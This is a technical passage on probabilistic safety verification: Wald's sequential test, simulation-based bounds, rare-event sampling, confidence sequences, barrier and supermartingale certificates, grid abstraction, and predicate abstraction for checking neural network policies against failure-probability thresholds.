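| 1% | 175 |
| 2.4% (the aircraft plan) | 270 |
| 4% | 660 |
| 4.9% | 1,020 |
| 6% | 580 |
| 10% | 140 |
| 20% | 46 |

At a failure probability of 4.9%, failures raise the score about as fast as safe runs lower it, so the score wanders until it reaches one of the limits by chance. The longest tests therefore tend to be of plans for which the designer would accept either answer. Younes and Musliner suggest capping the test at three times the peak average length, which here is about 3,050 runs. If the test reaches the cap, it accepts the plan when fewer than about 4.9% of the runs have failed. A cap this high has a negligible effect on the error rates.

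Narrowing the indifference region increases the number of runs much more than lowering the error rates does. Halving the region's width raises the peak average from about 1,020 runs to 4,100. Reducing both error rates from 5% to 1% instead raises it only to about 2,470. In an experiment by Legay and Viswanathan, lowering the error rate from one in a hundred to one in ten billion increased the number of runs from 335 to 1,467.

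Wald's limits are approximate because the score usually jumps a little past them. Either real error rate can therefore exceed its target, α or β, but the rates cannot exceed α/(1 − β) and β/(1 − α), both 5.3% here, and their sum cannot exceed α + β. In Legay and Viswanathan's example, a test designed for error rates of 20% and 10% had rates of 17.5% and 8.2% in simulation.

### What a 5% error rate covers

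If β is 5%, a plan with a failure probability of 6% or more passes at most about 5% of the time. The chance that an accepted plan is good also depends on which plans the planner proposes, so it need not be 95%. Younes and Simmons nevertheless write the guarantee as the probability of a hypothesis given the test's answer.

Suppose a planner proposes 1,000 plans, of which 990 have a failure probability of 6% and 10 have one of 1%. The test accepts about 50 of the bad plans and nearly all of the good ones, so five out of six accepted plans are bad. A planner that revises its plan after every rejection can also get a bad plan accepted. If it tries 20 plans that each have a 6% failure probability, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Lowering β to 0.1% reduces that chance to 2%. This takes relatively little extra simulation, so a designer who tests many plans should do it.

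### Huge models, but no open choices

The number of runs needed depends on the failure probability, the indifference region and the error rates, but not on the number of states. Twenty robots with four states each have about a trillion joint states, too many for most numerical methods, but simulating all twenty takes only about twenty times as long as simulating one. The length of each run matters more than the number of states, so the test is slow when the time limit is long and there are many short delays.

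Since the runs are independent, many computers can share the work. Legay and Viswanathan recommend giving the computers independent random number generators, which different starting seeds alone do not ensure. They also recommend adding the results to the test in a fixed order, because runs that end early in failure would otherwise tend to arrive first and make the plan look worse than it is.

Simulation has more trouble with nondeterminism. To simulate the slippery landing, an engineer has to specify how often the cleaner mops it. The engineer could test the plan under a few mopping schedules, but the worst one might not be among them. Numerical methods can find the worst case directly, because they take a maximum over the open choices in each state.

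### Simulation can never prove zero

A plan with failure probability p succeeds in all n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So if n runs all succeed, the failure probability is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A thousand successful runs give a bound of 0.3%. Reaching a bound of one in a billion takes about three billion successful runs, or 35 days at a thousand runs per second. A single failure would mean running many more.

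The bound 3/n stays above zero however large n is, so runs that all end the same way cannot show that an outcome is certain. Legay and Viswanathan simulated a circuit that converts analogue signals to digital ones, to find out whether an internal value would reach its limit. For one range of input signals, their test finished after 688 runs, and they concluded that the value reaches its limit with probability one. With their error rate of one in a thousand, 688 identical results show only that the probability is at least 99%.

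The problem is worse without a time limit. No feasible number of runs would distinguish a plan that never fails from one with a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure at every step, even though the second is certain to fail eventually. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coin that has only ever landed tails. Nobody can tell from those tosses whether it would land heads if tossed forever. Ruling out an unseen outcome requires knowing something about the model, such as which transitions are possible or how small their probabilities can be.

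### Making rare failures common

Rare failures are easier to study if the simulation makes them more frequent and then corrects for the change. In the earlier depot example, the stock of a spare part rises by one each day with probability 0.6 and otherwise falls by one. If the depot starts with 50 parts, the chance that it ever runs out is (2/3)⁵⁰, or about 1.6 in a billion. Plain simulation would need about 640 million runs, on average, to produce one such failure.

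*Importance sampling* simulates an altered system and gives every failing run a weight, which is the run's probability in the real system divided by its probability in the altered one. The average weight over all runs, with safe runs counting as zero, estimates the failure probability. For the depot, we can swap the two probabilities, so that the stock falls with probability 0.6 and always runs out in the end. A run in which the stock rises u times must have u + 50 falls, so its weight is

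(0.6/0.4)ᵘ × (0.4/0.6)ᵘ⁺⁵⁰ = (2/3)⁵⁰

Every run has the same weight, and a single run gives the exact answer.

Few real systems are this simple. According to *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012), a good altered system must fail often, and its different kinds of failure must occur in about the same proportions as in the real system.

Breaking the second condition can produce an estimate that looks precise, because the runs agree, but is far too low. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance that the manufacturer recalls the part on the first day, which empties the shelf. The true failure probability is then about one in a million. If the altered system leaves the chance of a recall unchanged, there is a 99.9% probability that 1,000 runs will include no recall. In that case, every run will return 1.6 in a billion, which is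 over 600 times too low.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that estimates for machines controlled by AI, such as self-driving cars, can also be dangerously low without any sign of trouble, because engineers don't know in advance which conditions make these machines fail. Their method trains a neural network to recognise those conditions and designs the sampling around them. It aims to produce a reliable bound on the failure probability.

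*Importance splitting* keeps the real probabilities but restarts the simulation from states that are closer to failure. For the depot, we could set levels at 45 parts, 40 parts and so on down to zero:

1. Start 1,000 runs at 50 parts and record the share that fall to 45. A run counts as safe once the stock is so high that a fall is practically impossible.
2. Start another 1,000 runs at 45 parts and record the share that fall to 40.
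3. Continue to zero, then multiply the ten shares together.

Each share should be about (2/3)⁵, or 13%, which is easy to estimate. With these 10,000 short runs, the standard error is about 26% of the answer. Plain simulation would need almost 10 billion runs to do as well. For a given number of levels, the estimate is most accurate when all the steps are equally likely, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015).

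Splitting works only if the levels measure real progress towards failure, and this can be hard to arrange when delays matter. Dengler, Budde and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, simulated a system that fails only if four components break down in a particular order before a deadline. Over 318 million plain runs, which took 30 hours, put the failure probability at about 5.2 in 10 million. They then gave each method 30 minutes:

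| Method | Estimate, per 10 million | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 1.8 | ± 3.6 |
| Splitting that ignores the timers | 7.1 | ± 7.0 |
| Splitting that uses the timers, best version | 4.3 | ± 1.4 |

The new method finds its levels by searching backwards from failure and tracking how much time could be left on each timer. One version that searched too far back returned 11 ± 4.6, a range that excludes the true value. When Dengler and colleagues allowed only 50,000 runs, plain simulation and ordinary splitting both produced no failures and returned 0 ± 0.

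### Intervals that are wrong too often

Those margins come from a textbook formula that Dengler and colleagues themselves call unsound. A method for computing 95% confidence intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. The textbook formula estimates the margin from the variation among the runs, so it gives a margin of zero when all the runs have the same outcome. If the true failure probability is 1%, there is a 60% chance that none of 50 runs fail. The interval then contains only zero and misses the true value. An older method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the exact probabilities of each number of failures. For 50 runs without a failure, it gives an interval from zero to 7.1%.

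A second mistake is to recalculate the interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. The width depends on the results, so a chance streak of successful runs can stop the simulation when the estimated failure probability is too low.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveys the default methods in current programs. Five of the eight programs that estimate probabilities from a fixed number of runs used a sound method, but only two of the ten that continue until they reach a given precision did. Both of those used a simple bound that needs 18,445 runs to estimate a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson method needs at most 9,701 runs for the same result, and the *modes* simulator now uses it for both kinds of task. Wald's test is also sound if wrong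 answers inside the indifference region are acceptable.

Averages are harder to estimate than probabilities. Suppose a plan usually costs nothing in repairs, but one run in a thousand costs £1,000, so the average is £1. A set of 500 runs includes an expensive one about 39% of the time, and otherwise the estimated average is zero. Budde and colleagues tested the textbook 95% confidence interval on a model of this kind, and it contained the true average only about 39% of the time.

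They also checked whether this happens in less extreme models, using 44 test cases from a standard collection. With 1,000 runs, the textbook interval was right significantly less than 95% of the time in 10 cases. When they instead stopped once the interval was narrow enough, this happened in 16 cases, and in the worst one the interval was right only 72% of the time.

If engineers know the largest loss a run can produce, whether in repair bills or injuries, they can calculate a sound interval for the average loss. If they don't, the runs can support only a lower bound, because an enormous loss that didn't occur in those runs could always raise the average. The runs then can't provide the upper bound that a safety decision needs.

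### Stopping whenever one likes

People who run simulations want to watch the results arrive and stop when they have seen enough. A *confidence sequence* lets them do this without invalidating the result. It provides a new interval after every run, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true value, however long the simulation continues. Ordinary 95% intervals lack this guarantee. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for the usual kinds of interval and a small enough error rate, some true probabilities are certain to fall outside the interval at some point if one keeps recalculating it.

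One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against a candidate value q for the failure probability. The gambler starts with one coin and, before each run, uses the earlier runs to predict the chance of failure. After the run, the gambler's wealth changes by the factor

(predicted probability of what happened) / (probability of what happened according to q)

If q is correct, the bets are fair, so the gambler's average wealth stays at one coin. By *Ville's inequality*, the chance of ever reaching 20 coins is then at most one in 20. So the program can discard q as soon as the gambler has 20 coins, and the values it hasn't discarded form the interval. Wald's test uses a similar product, but its two probabilities stay fixed, at 4% and 6% in the aircraft example.

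Being free to stop at any time loosens the upper bound on the failure probability. If the gambler begins by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely, then after n clean runs the wealth from betting against q is 1/((n + 1)(1 − q)ⁿ). After 1,000 clean runs, this rules out failure probabilities above about 1%. If the number of runs had been fixed at 1,000 in advance, the same clean runs would rule out everything above 0.3%.

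Kueffner and colleagues developed these sequences for Markov decision processes whose transition probabilities a program has to learn from runs. Earlier methods collected some runs, calculated an interval for each transition probability, and derived bounds on the best achievable chance of reaching the goal. If the bounds were too far apart, they collected more runs and tried again, using the full error allowance each time. Reusing the full allowance invalidates the correctness proofs of most of the earlier work that Kueffner and colleagues review. Their program needed about 50 times fewer samples, on average, than the one earlier method they know to be sound. That average counts a timeout as twice the worst method's result, so the factor partly reflects this convention.

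### What else do the runs show?

A test that records only whether each run failed ignores how close the others came. Suppose a drone flies past a wall, and for each of 10,000 runs the program records its smallest distance from the wall. Here are the results for two plans, neither of which ever led to a collision:

| Smallest distance | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 4% of runs | none |
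| 50 cm | none | 4% of runs |
| 60 cm | 6% of runs | 6% of runs |
| 100 cm | 90% of runs | 90% of runs |

The 5% *quantile* is the smallest distance v such that at least 5% of runs come within v of the wall. It is 60 cm for both plans, because it doesn't depend on how close the worst 4% came. The *conditional value-at-risk* at 5% is the average over the worst 5% of runs. For plan A, these are the 4% at 10 cm and another 1% at 60 cm, so the average is

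(4 × 10 + 1 × 60)/5 = 20 cm

For plan B it is 52 cm. A designer would prefer plan B, although neither the number of collisions nor the quantile distinguishes it from plan A.

These figures describe the simulated runs, and the true values may differ. The *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality* limits the difference for every distance at once. Let F(x) be the true probability that the drone comes within x of the wall, and let F̂(x) be the share of n runs in which it does. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than

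√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

at any x. For 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, this is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. In plan A, the true probability of coming within 10 cm is therefore between 2.6% and 5.4%. If the designer later decides that 30 cm is the distance that matters, the same runs and the same guarantee still apply.

To bound the conditional value-at-risk, a program calculates it for the most pessimistic and most optimistic distributions within this margin. For plan A, the pessimistic distribution moves 1.36% of the runs from the largest distance to zero, which gives 7 cm. The optimistic one gives 34 cm. The quantile is less certain. It could be anywhere from 10 cm to 60 cm, because the true share of runs within 10 cm could be just above or just below 5%.

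The margin of 1.4 percentage points is the same for common and rare outcomes, so the inequality is little help when the threshold is very small. Reducing the margin to one in a million would take almost two trillion runs.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, added these calculations to modes. One of their test models has 17 billion states and describes a collector who draws coupons until the set is complete. They looked at the number of draws in 1,000 runs:

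| Quantity | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30% quantile | 10 | 10 to 11 |
| Average of the lowest 30% | 8.7 | 7.3 to 9.2 |
| Average of all runs | 12.9 | 11.8 to infinity |

With only 100 runs, the interval for the quantile was already narrow, at 9 to 11, but the interval for the average of the lowest 30% ran from 4.6 to 10.1. The runs give no upper limit for the overall average, because a very unlucky collector could keep drawing for any length of time. They do give one for the average of the lowest 30%, which leaves out the largest values. For repair costs, the large values are the harmful ones, so a designer needs the average of the highest values. Simulated runs can give an upper limit for that average only if the designer knows the largest possible cost.

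## How can a bound on failure be proved when the states cannot be listed?

Simulation works with any number of states but can't cover an unlimited future, and the numerical methods that can cover it need a list of states. For a machine whose position and speed vary continuously, engineers can sometimes use a *certificate* instead, which is a function that assigns a number to every state. If they show that a single step of the plan changes this number in a suitable way, a bound on the failure probability follows for the whole run, regardless of how they found the function.

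### Certificates that prove zero

Suppose a drone flies down a corridor with a wall 30 centimetres to either side of its centre line. Each second, the controller halves the drone's deviation from the line, and then a gust pushes the drone at most 10 centimetres to either side. If x is the deviation and w is the gust's push, the next deviation is x/2 + w. The drone starts within 20 centimetres of the line.

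Let B(x) = |x| − 20. Whatever the gust, the next value of B is at most

|x|/2 + 10 − 20 = ½ · B(x)

So if B is zero or negative now, it is still zero or negative a second later, and so on forever. At the walls B is 10, so the drone never hits them.

B is a *barrier function*. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, give the general conditions for plans that act on noisy sensor readings:

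- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- B is above 0 in every failure state.
- For every state and every disturbance in the support, the next value of B is at most (1 − λ) times the current one, where λ is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1.

For the drone, λ is ½. The control barrier functions described earlier have the opposite sign and are positive inside the safe region. The states where B is at most 0 include every state the plan can reach, so a barrier function is a formula that over-approximates the reachable states. The third condition depends only on the support of the disturbance, not on the weights, so this method can only prove that the failure probability is zero.

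If gusts can reach 16 centimetres, no barrier function exists for this drone, however rare such gusts are. Five gusts of nearly full strength in the same direction would push it from the centre line into a wall, because its deviation would grow to about 16, 24, 28, 30 and then 31 centimetres.

### From "every disturbance" to "on average"

A *supermartingale certificate* relaxes the third condition. B must be at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 in the failure states, and in every safe state its expected next value must not exceed its current value. A gust may now raise B if other gusts lower it enough to compensate. The probability of ever failing is then at most the value of B in the starting state.

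This follows from Ville's inequality, which also limited the gambler's winnings in the confidence sequences of the previous section. If we freeze the value of B once a run fails, it still never rises on average, so after n steps its average over all runs is at most B(start). The value is at least 1 in every run that has failed and at least 0 in every other run, so the probability of failing within n steps is at most B(start). This is true for every n, so the probability of ever failing is also at most B(start).

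A reachability check gives no useful answer for a robot that mows a field beside a ditch and moves as follows. Each step takes it one pace towards the ditch with probability 0.3 and one pace away with probability 0.7. Let x be the net number of paces it has moved towards the ditch. The robot starts at x = 0 and falls in at x = 10, and the field has no far edge. Ten steps in a row towards the ditch are possible, so the check returns "reachable".

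Now take B(x) = (3/7)^(10−x), which is 1 at the ditch. Its expected next value is

0.3 · (3/7)^(9−x) + 0.7 · (3/7)^(11−x) = (3/7)^(10−x) · (0.7 + 0.3) = B(x)

B therefore never rises on average, and the robot falls into the ditch with probability at most B(0) = (3/7)^10, or about 0.0002, however long it mows. The bound is exact here because, on runs that never reach the ditch, the robot drifts ever further away and B tends to zero.

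The same idea works when the positions can't be numbered. Let each step be a Gaussian random distance with a mean of 0.4 paces away from the ditch, as before, and a standard deviation of one pace. A single step could now take the robot anywhere, so every position is reachable. With B(x) = e^(0.8(x−10)), one step multiplies B on average by

e^(−0.4 · 0.8 + 0.8²/2) = e⁰ = 1

The failure probability is at most e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%.

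An average condition like this one limits the failure probability without making it zero. In the refuted theorem about Brownian noise, a condition on an average rate of change was supposed to make the probability exactly zero.

### When failure is certain in the end

The mower's field has no far edge, which helps keep its failure probability below 1. The drone's corridor has walls on both sides, and Gaussian gusts give the drone at least some fixed chance of hitting one every second, so it eventually hits one with probability 1. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this happens whenever Gaussian disturbances act on a system with a bounded safe region. Any supermartingale certificate for such a system must start at a value of at least 1, because that value is an upper bound on a failure probability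 that really is 1, so the certificate can't prove a useful bound.

A time limit makes the question meaningful again. Suppose B may rise on average, but by at most c per step, and the limit is T steps. Add c to B for every step that remains. The total never rises on average, because each step uses up one c. It starts at B(start) + cT, and it is at least 1 if the run fails within the limit. The earlier argument then gives

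failure probability within T steps ≤ B(start) + cT

Suppose a robot starts midway between two walls, each ten paces away, and moves one pace left or right with equal probability at each step. If x is its position relative to the start, the average of (x + 1)² and (x − 1)² is x² + 1, so B(x) = x²/100 rises by 0.01 per step on average. This bounds the probability of reaching a wall within ten steps at 10%. The true probability is 2/1,024, or about 0.2%, because the robot must take all ten steps in the same direction to reach a wall.

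The bound is loose because c has to be at least the expected rise in B at the worst safe state. Choosing a function that stays flatter in the middle doesn't easily fix this. With B(x) = x⁴/10,000, the expected rise is only 0.0001 at the centre but 0.0487 one pace from a wall. The bound for ten steps is then 49%, even though the robot can't get that close to a wall before its ninth step.

It helps to let B grow on average by a factor g per step instead of by a fixed amount. Then B/gᵗ, where t is the number of steps taken, never rises on average, so the probability of failure within T steps is at most g^T · B(start). For the same robot, B(x) = (3^x + 3^(−x))/3^10 grows on average by a factor of 5/3 per step, and the bound for ten steps is 0.56%.

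### A program that tries zero first

Certificates can be guessed for few real systems, so UniQQ, a program by Zhi and colleagues, trains a neural network to serve as B. It first searches for a barrier function, which would prove that failure has probability zero. If it finds none in the time allowed, it searches for a supermartingale certificate that bounds the probability of failure over unlimited time. If that bound is too weak, it computes bounds on the probability of failure within limited times.

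They tested UniQQ on four simulated tasks, each with a neural network as the controller. In CartPole, the controller has to balance a pole on a cart, and in Pendulum it has to swing a pendulum up and keep it upright. In Tora, it has to steady a cart on a spring by turning an arm, and in B1 it has to keep a two-dimensional system out of a danger zone. Each sensor reading was off by a random amount of up to r. For comparison, the researchers simulated 10,000 runs from each of 10,000 initial states.

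Without noise, UniQQ proved all four controllers safe. With noise, the results were:

| Task | Noise r | Ordinary barrier function | Failed runs in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.01 | Unknown | 0 |
| CartPole | 0.03 | Unknown | 207 |
| Pendulum | 0.01 | Unknown | 675 |
| Pendulum | 0.03 | Unknown | 720 |
| Tora | 0.02 | Unknown | 0 |
| Tora | 0.04 | Unknown | 1,113 |
| B1 | 0.1 | proved safe | 0 |
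| B1 | 0.2 | Unknown | 43 |

"Unknown" means only that the search failed. In five of the seven cases, no search could have succeeded, because simulated runs had failed. In the other two, CartPole at 0.01 and Tora at 0.02, a hundred million runs produced no failure. This puts the average failure probability below about 3 in 100 million, with 95% confidence, but only for runs of that length.

For these two cases, Zhi and colleagues report a proof that the probability of failure is zero, using a weaker condition. With an ordinary barrier function B, every step from a state where B is at most 0 must keep it at most 0, even if the plan never visits that state. The *2-inductive* version requires B to be at most 0 at the start and after one step. After that, whenever B is at most 0 in two consecutive states, it must be at most 0 in the next. A state from which B can jump above 0 then doesn't break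 the proof, provided it isn't a starting state and B is above 0 in every state that leads to it.

For the noisier settings, UniQQ computed bounds on the failure probability that were consistent with the simulated frequencies. The paper plots these bounds averaged over the 10,000 initial states, so the bound for some states could be worse. Certificates that give an upper bound on the probability of ever failing took an average of 39 minutes to compute for CartPole and just under 5 minutes for Tora. The 2-inductive versions were about 25% faster but gave looser bounds. Zhi and colleagues also penalised the network during training when its bound was far from the simulated frequency, which tightened the guaranteed probabilities of staying safe by 47.5% on average.

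The mathematics behind some of these bounds needs repair. UniQQ checks the supermartingale condition only on a grid of states. To cover the states in between, the published check requires the expected value of B to fall by a certain margin at every safe grid point. The margin depends on the grid spacing and on how steeply B, the controller and the system can change. At the grid point nearest the state where B is lowest, B cannot fall that far because it is already too close to its minimum. The check could work if it exempted a region around the lowest values that the system provably never leaves. With a time limit, the allowance c can absorb the margin. The printed check for 2-inductive barrier functions has the same problem, so the two proofs of zero failure probability are less certain than they appear.

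One of the bounds for limited times is also wrong as stated. It applies to functions B whose expected next value is at most B/α + β, where α and β are constants. Consider a machine that fails with probability 0.1 at every step, and let B be 0 before failure and 1 after it. With α = 2 and β = 0.1, the conditions hold and the formula puts the failure probability below 20% for any time limit, but the true probability after ten steps is 65%. The proof fails because B stays at 1 after a failure instead of shrinking. The formula is sound if α is at most 1 and β isn't negative, which includes the growth by a factor g described above.

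### Does a certificate always exist?

For a plain bound without a time limit, the failure probability itself, as a function of the state, is always a perfect certificate. It is 1 in the failure states, and in every other state it equals its average value at the next step. The function for the mowing robot was an example. But if the failure probability in every state were already known, no certificate would be needed. In practice, engineers search among polynomials of a given degree or networks of a given size, which may not include the perfect function.

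A bound is harder to prove when a plan has to reach a goal before it fails. Suppose a robot wanders along a landing, moving one pace left or right with equal probability. The stairs are at position 0, a parcel hatch is at 10, and the landing has no far end. The robot starts at 9 and only has to drop its parcel through the hatch before it falls down the stairs. It keeps wandering after the delivery and will eventually fall, so a certificate for staying safe forever gives no useful bound on the probability that it falls before delivering the parcel.

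Cao and colleagues compare several conditions for such tasks. One of them uses a function v that is at most 1 at the goal and at most 0 in the failure states. Until the run ends, the expected value of v after the next step must be at least its current value. The average value of v at the end of a run is then at least v(start). Only successful runs can end with a positive value, and that value is at most 1, so the probability of success is at least v(start). For the robot, v(x) = x/10 meets the conditions and proves that the chance of delivery is at least 90%, which is also the exact probability.

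Cao and colleagues note that if a run is certain to end eventually in success or failure, a v satisfying this condition exists exactly when the probability of success is at least the required value. Two other conditions in their comparison assume a region that no disturbance can push the system out of. A proof that a region has this property is a proof about the support, and when Gaussian noise acts in every direction, only the whole space has it.

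A *converse theorem* guarantees that a certificate exists whenever the plan has the desired property. Without one, a designer whose search fails can't tell whether the plan is inadequate or the conditions are too strict. Xue and Ong prove one that doesn't assume that runs end in *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026). They discount later successes by requiring v to be at most γ times its expected next value, for some γ below 1. A run that never ends then adds nothing to the bound, but discounting also makes the bound slightly weaker. For the robot and the hatch, the best function with γ = 0.99 proves at least an 85% chance of delivery, and with γ = 0.999 it proves at least 89.4%. Any threshold strictly below 90% can be proved if γ is close enough to 1.

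Earlier work had established this for a single starting state. With a whole region of starting states, the γ that each state needs might creep towards 1 across the region, and then no single γ below 1 would work for all of them. Xue and Ong rule this out under four assumptions:

- The region of starting states is closed and bounded.
- The next state depends continuously on the current one.
- The safe region and the goal don't include their own boundaries.
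- Every starting state has a probability of success strictly above the threshold.

Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) extend completeness to requirements about the whole future of a run, for systems with a countably infinite set of states. Their example is a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets $1 on a coin flip. The coin is fair unless the gambler is in debt, when the probability of winning falls to (1 − ε)/2. The question is whether the gambler will end up in debt forever.

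If ε is 0.4, the gambler in debt wins each bet with probability 0.3, the same as the mower's probability of stepping towards the ditch. From a debt of $1, the probability of ever getting back to zero is 3/7, so each fall into debt has a 4/7 chance of being permanent. A solvent gambler bets on a fair coin and is certain to fall into debt again. Permanent debt is therefore certain in the end, even though the gambler may recover many times first.

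Abate and Ichtchenko show that any requirement of this kind splits into similar parts, some about staying in a region and others about reaching one with certainty. If the requirement holds with probability one, certificates exist for all the parts. If it holds with a lower probability, certificates exist for any bound strictly below that probability. Earlier rules that used ordinary numerical functions could fail on systems that met such a requirement.

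None of these theorems gives a method for finding the function. If a search among polynomials of degree 4 fails, the plan may still be safe.

### Certificates or grids?

The alternative is to divide the continuous space into finitely many cells and go back to numerical computation. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) shows that both methods approximate the recursion for time limits. With continuous states, each step of that recursion would require computing infinitely many averages.

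A certificate replaces the recursion with a function B, which is at least 1 in the failure states and at least 0 elsewhere, and a single number c, the largest expected rise in B over one step from any safe state. A grid method keeps the recursion but divides the states into cells and gives all points in a cell the same value. For each pair of cells, a program finds the lowest and highest probability of moving from any point in the first to the second. At each step of the recursion, it uses the combination of probabilities within those limits that makes failure most likely.

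Laurenti and Lahijanian compare the methods on a point that moves along a line by a Gaussian distance with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step. It starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and fails if it leaves the interval from −1 to 1 within ten steps. The true failure probability from the worst starting point is about 1.1%. The proved upper bounds were:

| Method | Upper bound on failure |
|---|---|
| Certificate: 1 in failure states, 0 elsewhere | 100% |
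| Certificate: polynomial of degree 4 | 17.25% |
| Grid of 20 cells | 24.4% |
| Grid of 100 cells | 2.5% |

The first certificate fails because a point at the edge of the safe interval has probability ½ of leaving it in the next step. This makes c equal to ½, and adding it over ten steps gives a bound far above 100%. The polynomial rises more gently towards the edge and gives a much better bound. But even high-degree polynomials and neural networks gave bounds far from the true value on this simple problem. A certificate is usually loose when the risk is concentrated in a few states that the plan seldom visits, and the looseness grows with the time limit because c is added at every step.

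A grid gives a loose bound when its cells are large compared with the distance the system moves in a step. In the coarse grid, each cell is as wide as a typical step, and the worst-case assumption allows the point to move across its cell every time. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the bound converges to the true probability as the cells shrink, provided that the safe region is a bounded box and the transition probabilities change smoothly enough from one state to the next. Certificates with an allowance c have no such guarantee in general. If a designer's threshold were 20%, the polynomial's bound would be low enough to accept this plan, but at 5% only the fine grid's bound would be.

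The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. One variable needed 100 cells, so a drone described by six variables, three for position and three for velocity, would need a trillion at the same resolution. A polynomial of degree 4 in six variables has only 210 coefficients, and if the system's equations are also polynomial, a program can often find a certificate without a grid. This advantage shrinks for harder systems, which may need polynomials of higher degree. It can disappear if B is a neural network, because the work needed to prove that the network meets the conditions also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

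## Can a learned neural policy be checked against a probability threshold?

In reinforcement learning, a program improves a plan by trial and error, and the finished plan is often a neural network. The network calculates a score for every action in the current state, and the program takes the highest-scoring action. It is easy to run such a plan from one starting state but hard to check whether it is safe from all of them, because even toy tasks can have too many states to list, and the network may give similar states different actions.

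The most mature tools check one decision at a time. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. A tool can prove that the network never chooses "forward" there, as long as the sensor noise stays within a given limit. But a policy can pass this test at every step and still fail, because small errors add up over a run. To bound the failure probability, a checker has to analyze the network and its environment together. A group at Saarland University did this, initially to check whether failure was reachable and later to check its probability against a threshold.

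### Grouping states by the conditions they meet

Their method builds on *predicate abstraction*, which groups states that meet the same conditions. Suppose a state consists of two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 5. The single condition "x ≥ y" splits the 36 states into two groups, 21 that meet it and 15 that don't. An action that subtracts 1 from x can lead from the first group to the second, for example when x = y = 1, so the abstraction has an arrow from the first group to the second.

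Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, build a *policy predicate abstraction*, which keeps an arrow between two groups of states only if the network would take it in at least one state. The subtraction crosses from one group to the other in only five states, those where x and y are equal and above zero, so its arrow is removed if the network chooses another action in all five.

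The program then searches from every group that contains a possible starting state. If it never reaches a group that contains a failure state, the policy is safe, because every real run follows arrows in the graph. A path to failure in the graph may be a false alarm, as in any over-approximation.

Before drawing an arrow, the program uses a constraint solver to check whether the first group contains a state where the network chooses the action and the action leads to the second group. The solver needs the whole network expressed as constraints. In these networks, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Each neuron therefore has two cases, and every additional neuron doubles the number of combinations.

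To save time, the program first lets the variables take fractional values, because a fast solver called Marabou can solve that version of the problem. If no fractional solution exists, no whole-number solution exists either. If Marabou returns a solution with x = 2.5, the program searches again, once with x ≤ 2 and once with x ≥ 3. Without these shortcuts, the method hardly ever finished.

### Chance without the odds

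The 2022 method treats chance as nondeterminism. If moving a block can succeed or fail, the graph has an arrow for each outcome but no probabilities on the arrows. The method is therefore a qualitative check, like CIRCA's original one.

This affected the choice of test problems. In Racetrack, a car has to get round a course without hitting a wall. In the usual version the road is slippery, so any action may fail, and a crash is always possible because they might all fail. Vinzent and colleagues removed the slipperiness because the check would otherwise have rejected every policy, however good.

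In other tasks, the policy could avoid failure whatever happened. In Blocksworld, a policy moves blocks between stacks and fails if too many blocks are on the table. The method proved these policies safe even though moves could fail. In a sliding-tile puzzle, it proved one policy safe from 4,839 of 4,900 groups of starting states. A simpler program that listed every reachable state ran out of memory on both tasks.

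### Finding the conditions automatically

The researchers chose the conditions by hand in 2022. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticises this because it makes testing much more laborious. Using too few conditions leaves many false alarms in the graph, while using too many makes the graph too large to build.

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice of conditions with the standard technique of *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*. The program starts with a coarse graph and looks for a path to failure. If a real run can follow the path, the policy is unsafe. If not, the program adds conditions that remove the false alarm and searches again.

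A path can be a false alarm because the system's own rules make it impossible or because the network would choose a different action along the way. Suppose a path requires subtraction in the group "x ≥ y", but the run being checked arrives there at x = y = 3, where the network chooses another action. The arrow exists only because the network subtracts at x = y = 5. The program then adds the conditions "x < 5" and "y < 5", which put these two states in different groups. This method, called *witness splitting*, approximates the boundary between the network's choices with straight cuts, so a complicated boundary may need many of them.

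In tests against nuXmv, an established model checker, only the new method proved any policies safe, although nuXmv was sometimes better at finding failures.

### A counterexample made of many paths

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, add probabilities back to the graph. If a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and drops the block with probability 0.2, the graph records both numbers and the group that each outcome leads to. The result is a Markov decision process in which an adversary settles any open choices in the environment and can also choose, at every step, which state of the current group the system is in. The highest failure probability that this adversary can cause is an upper bound on the real probability of ever failing. The policy passes the check if this bound is at or below the threshold.

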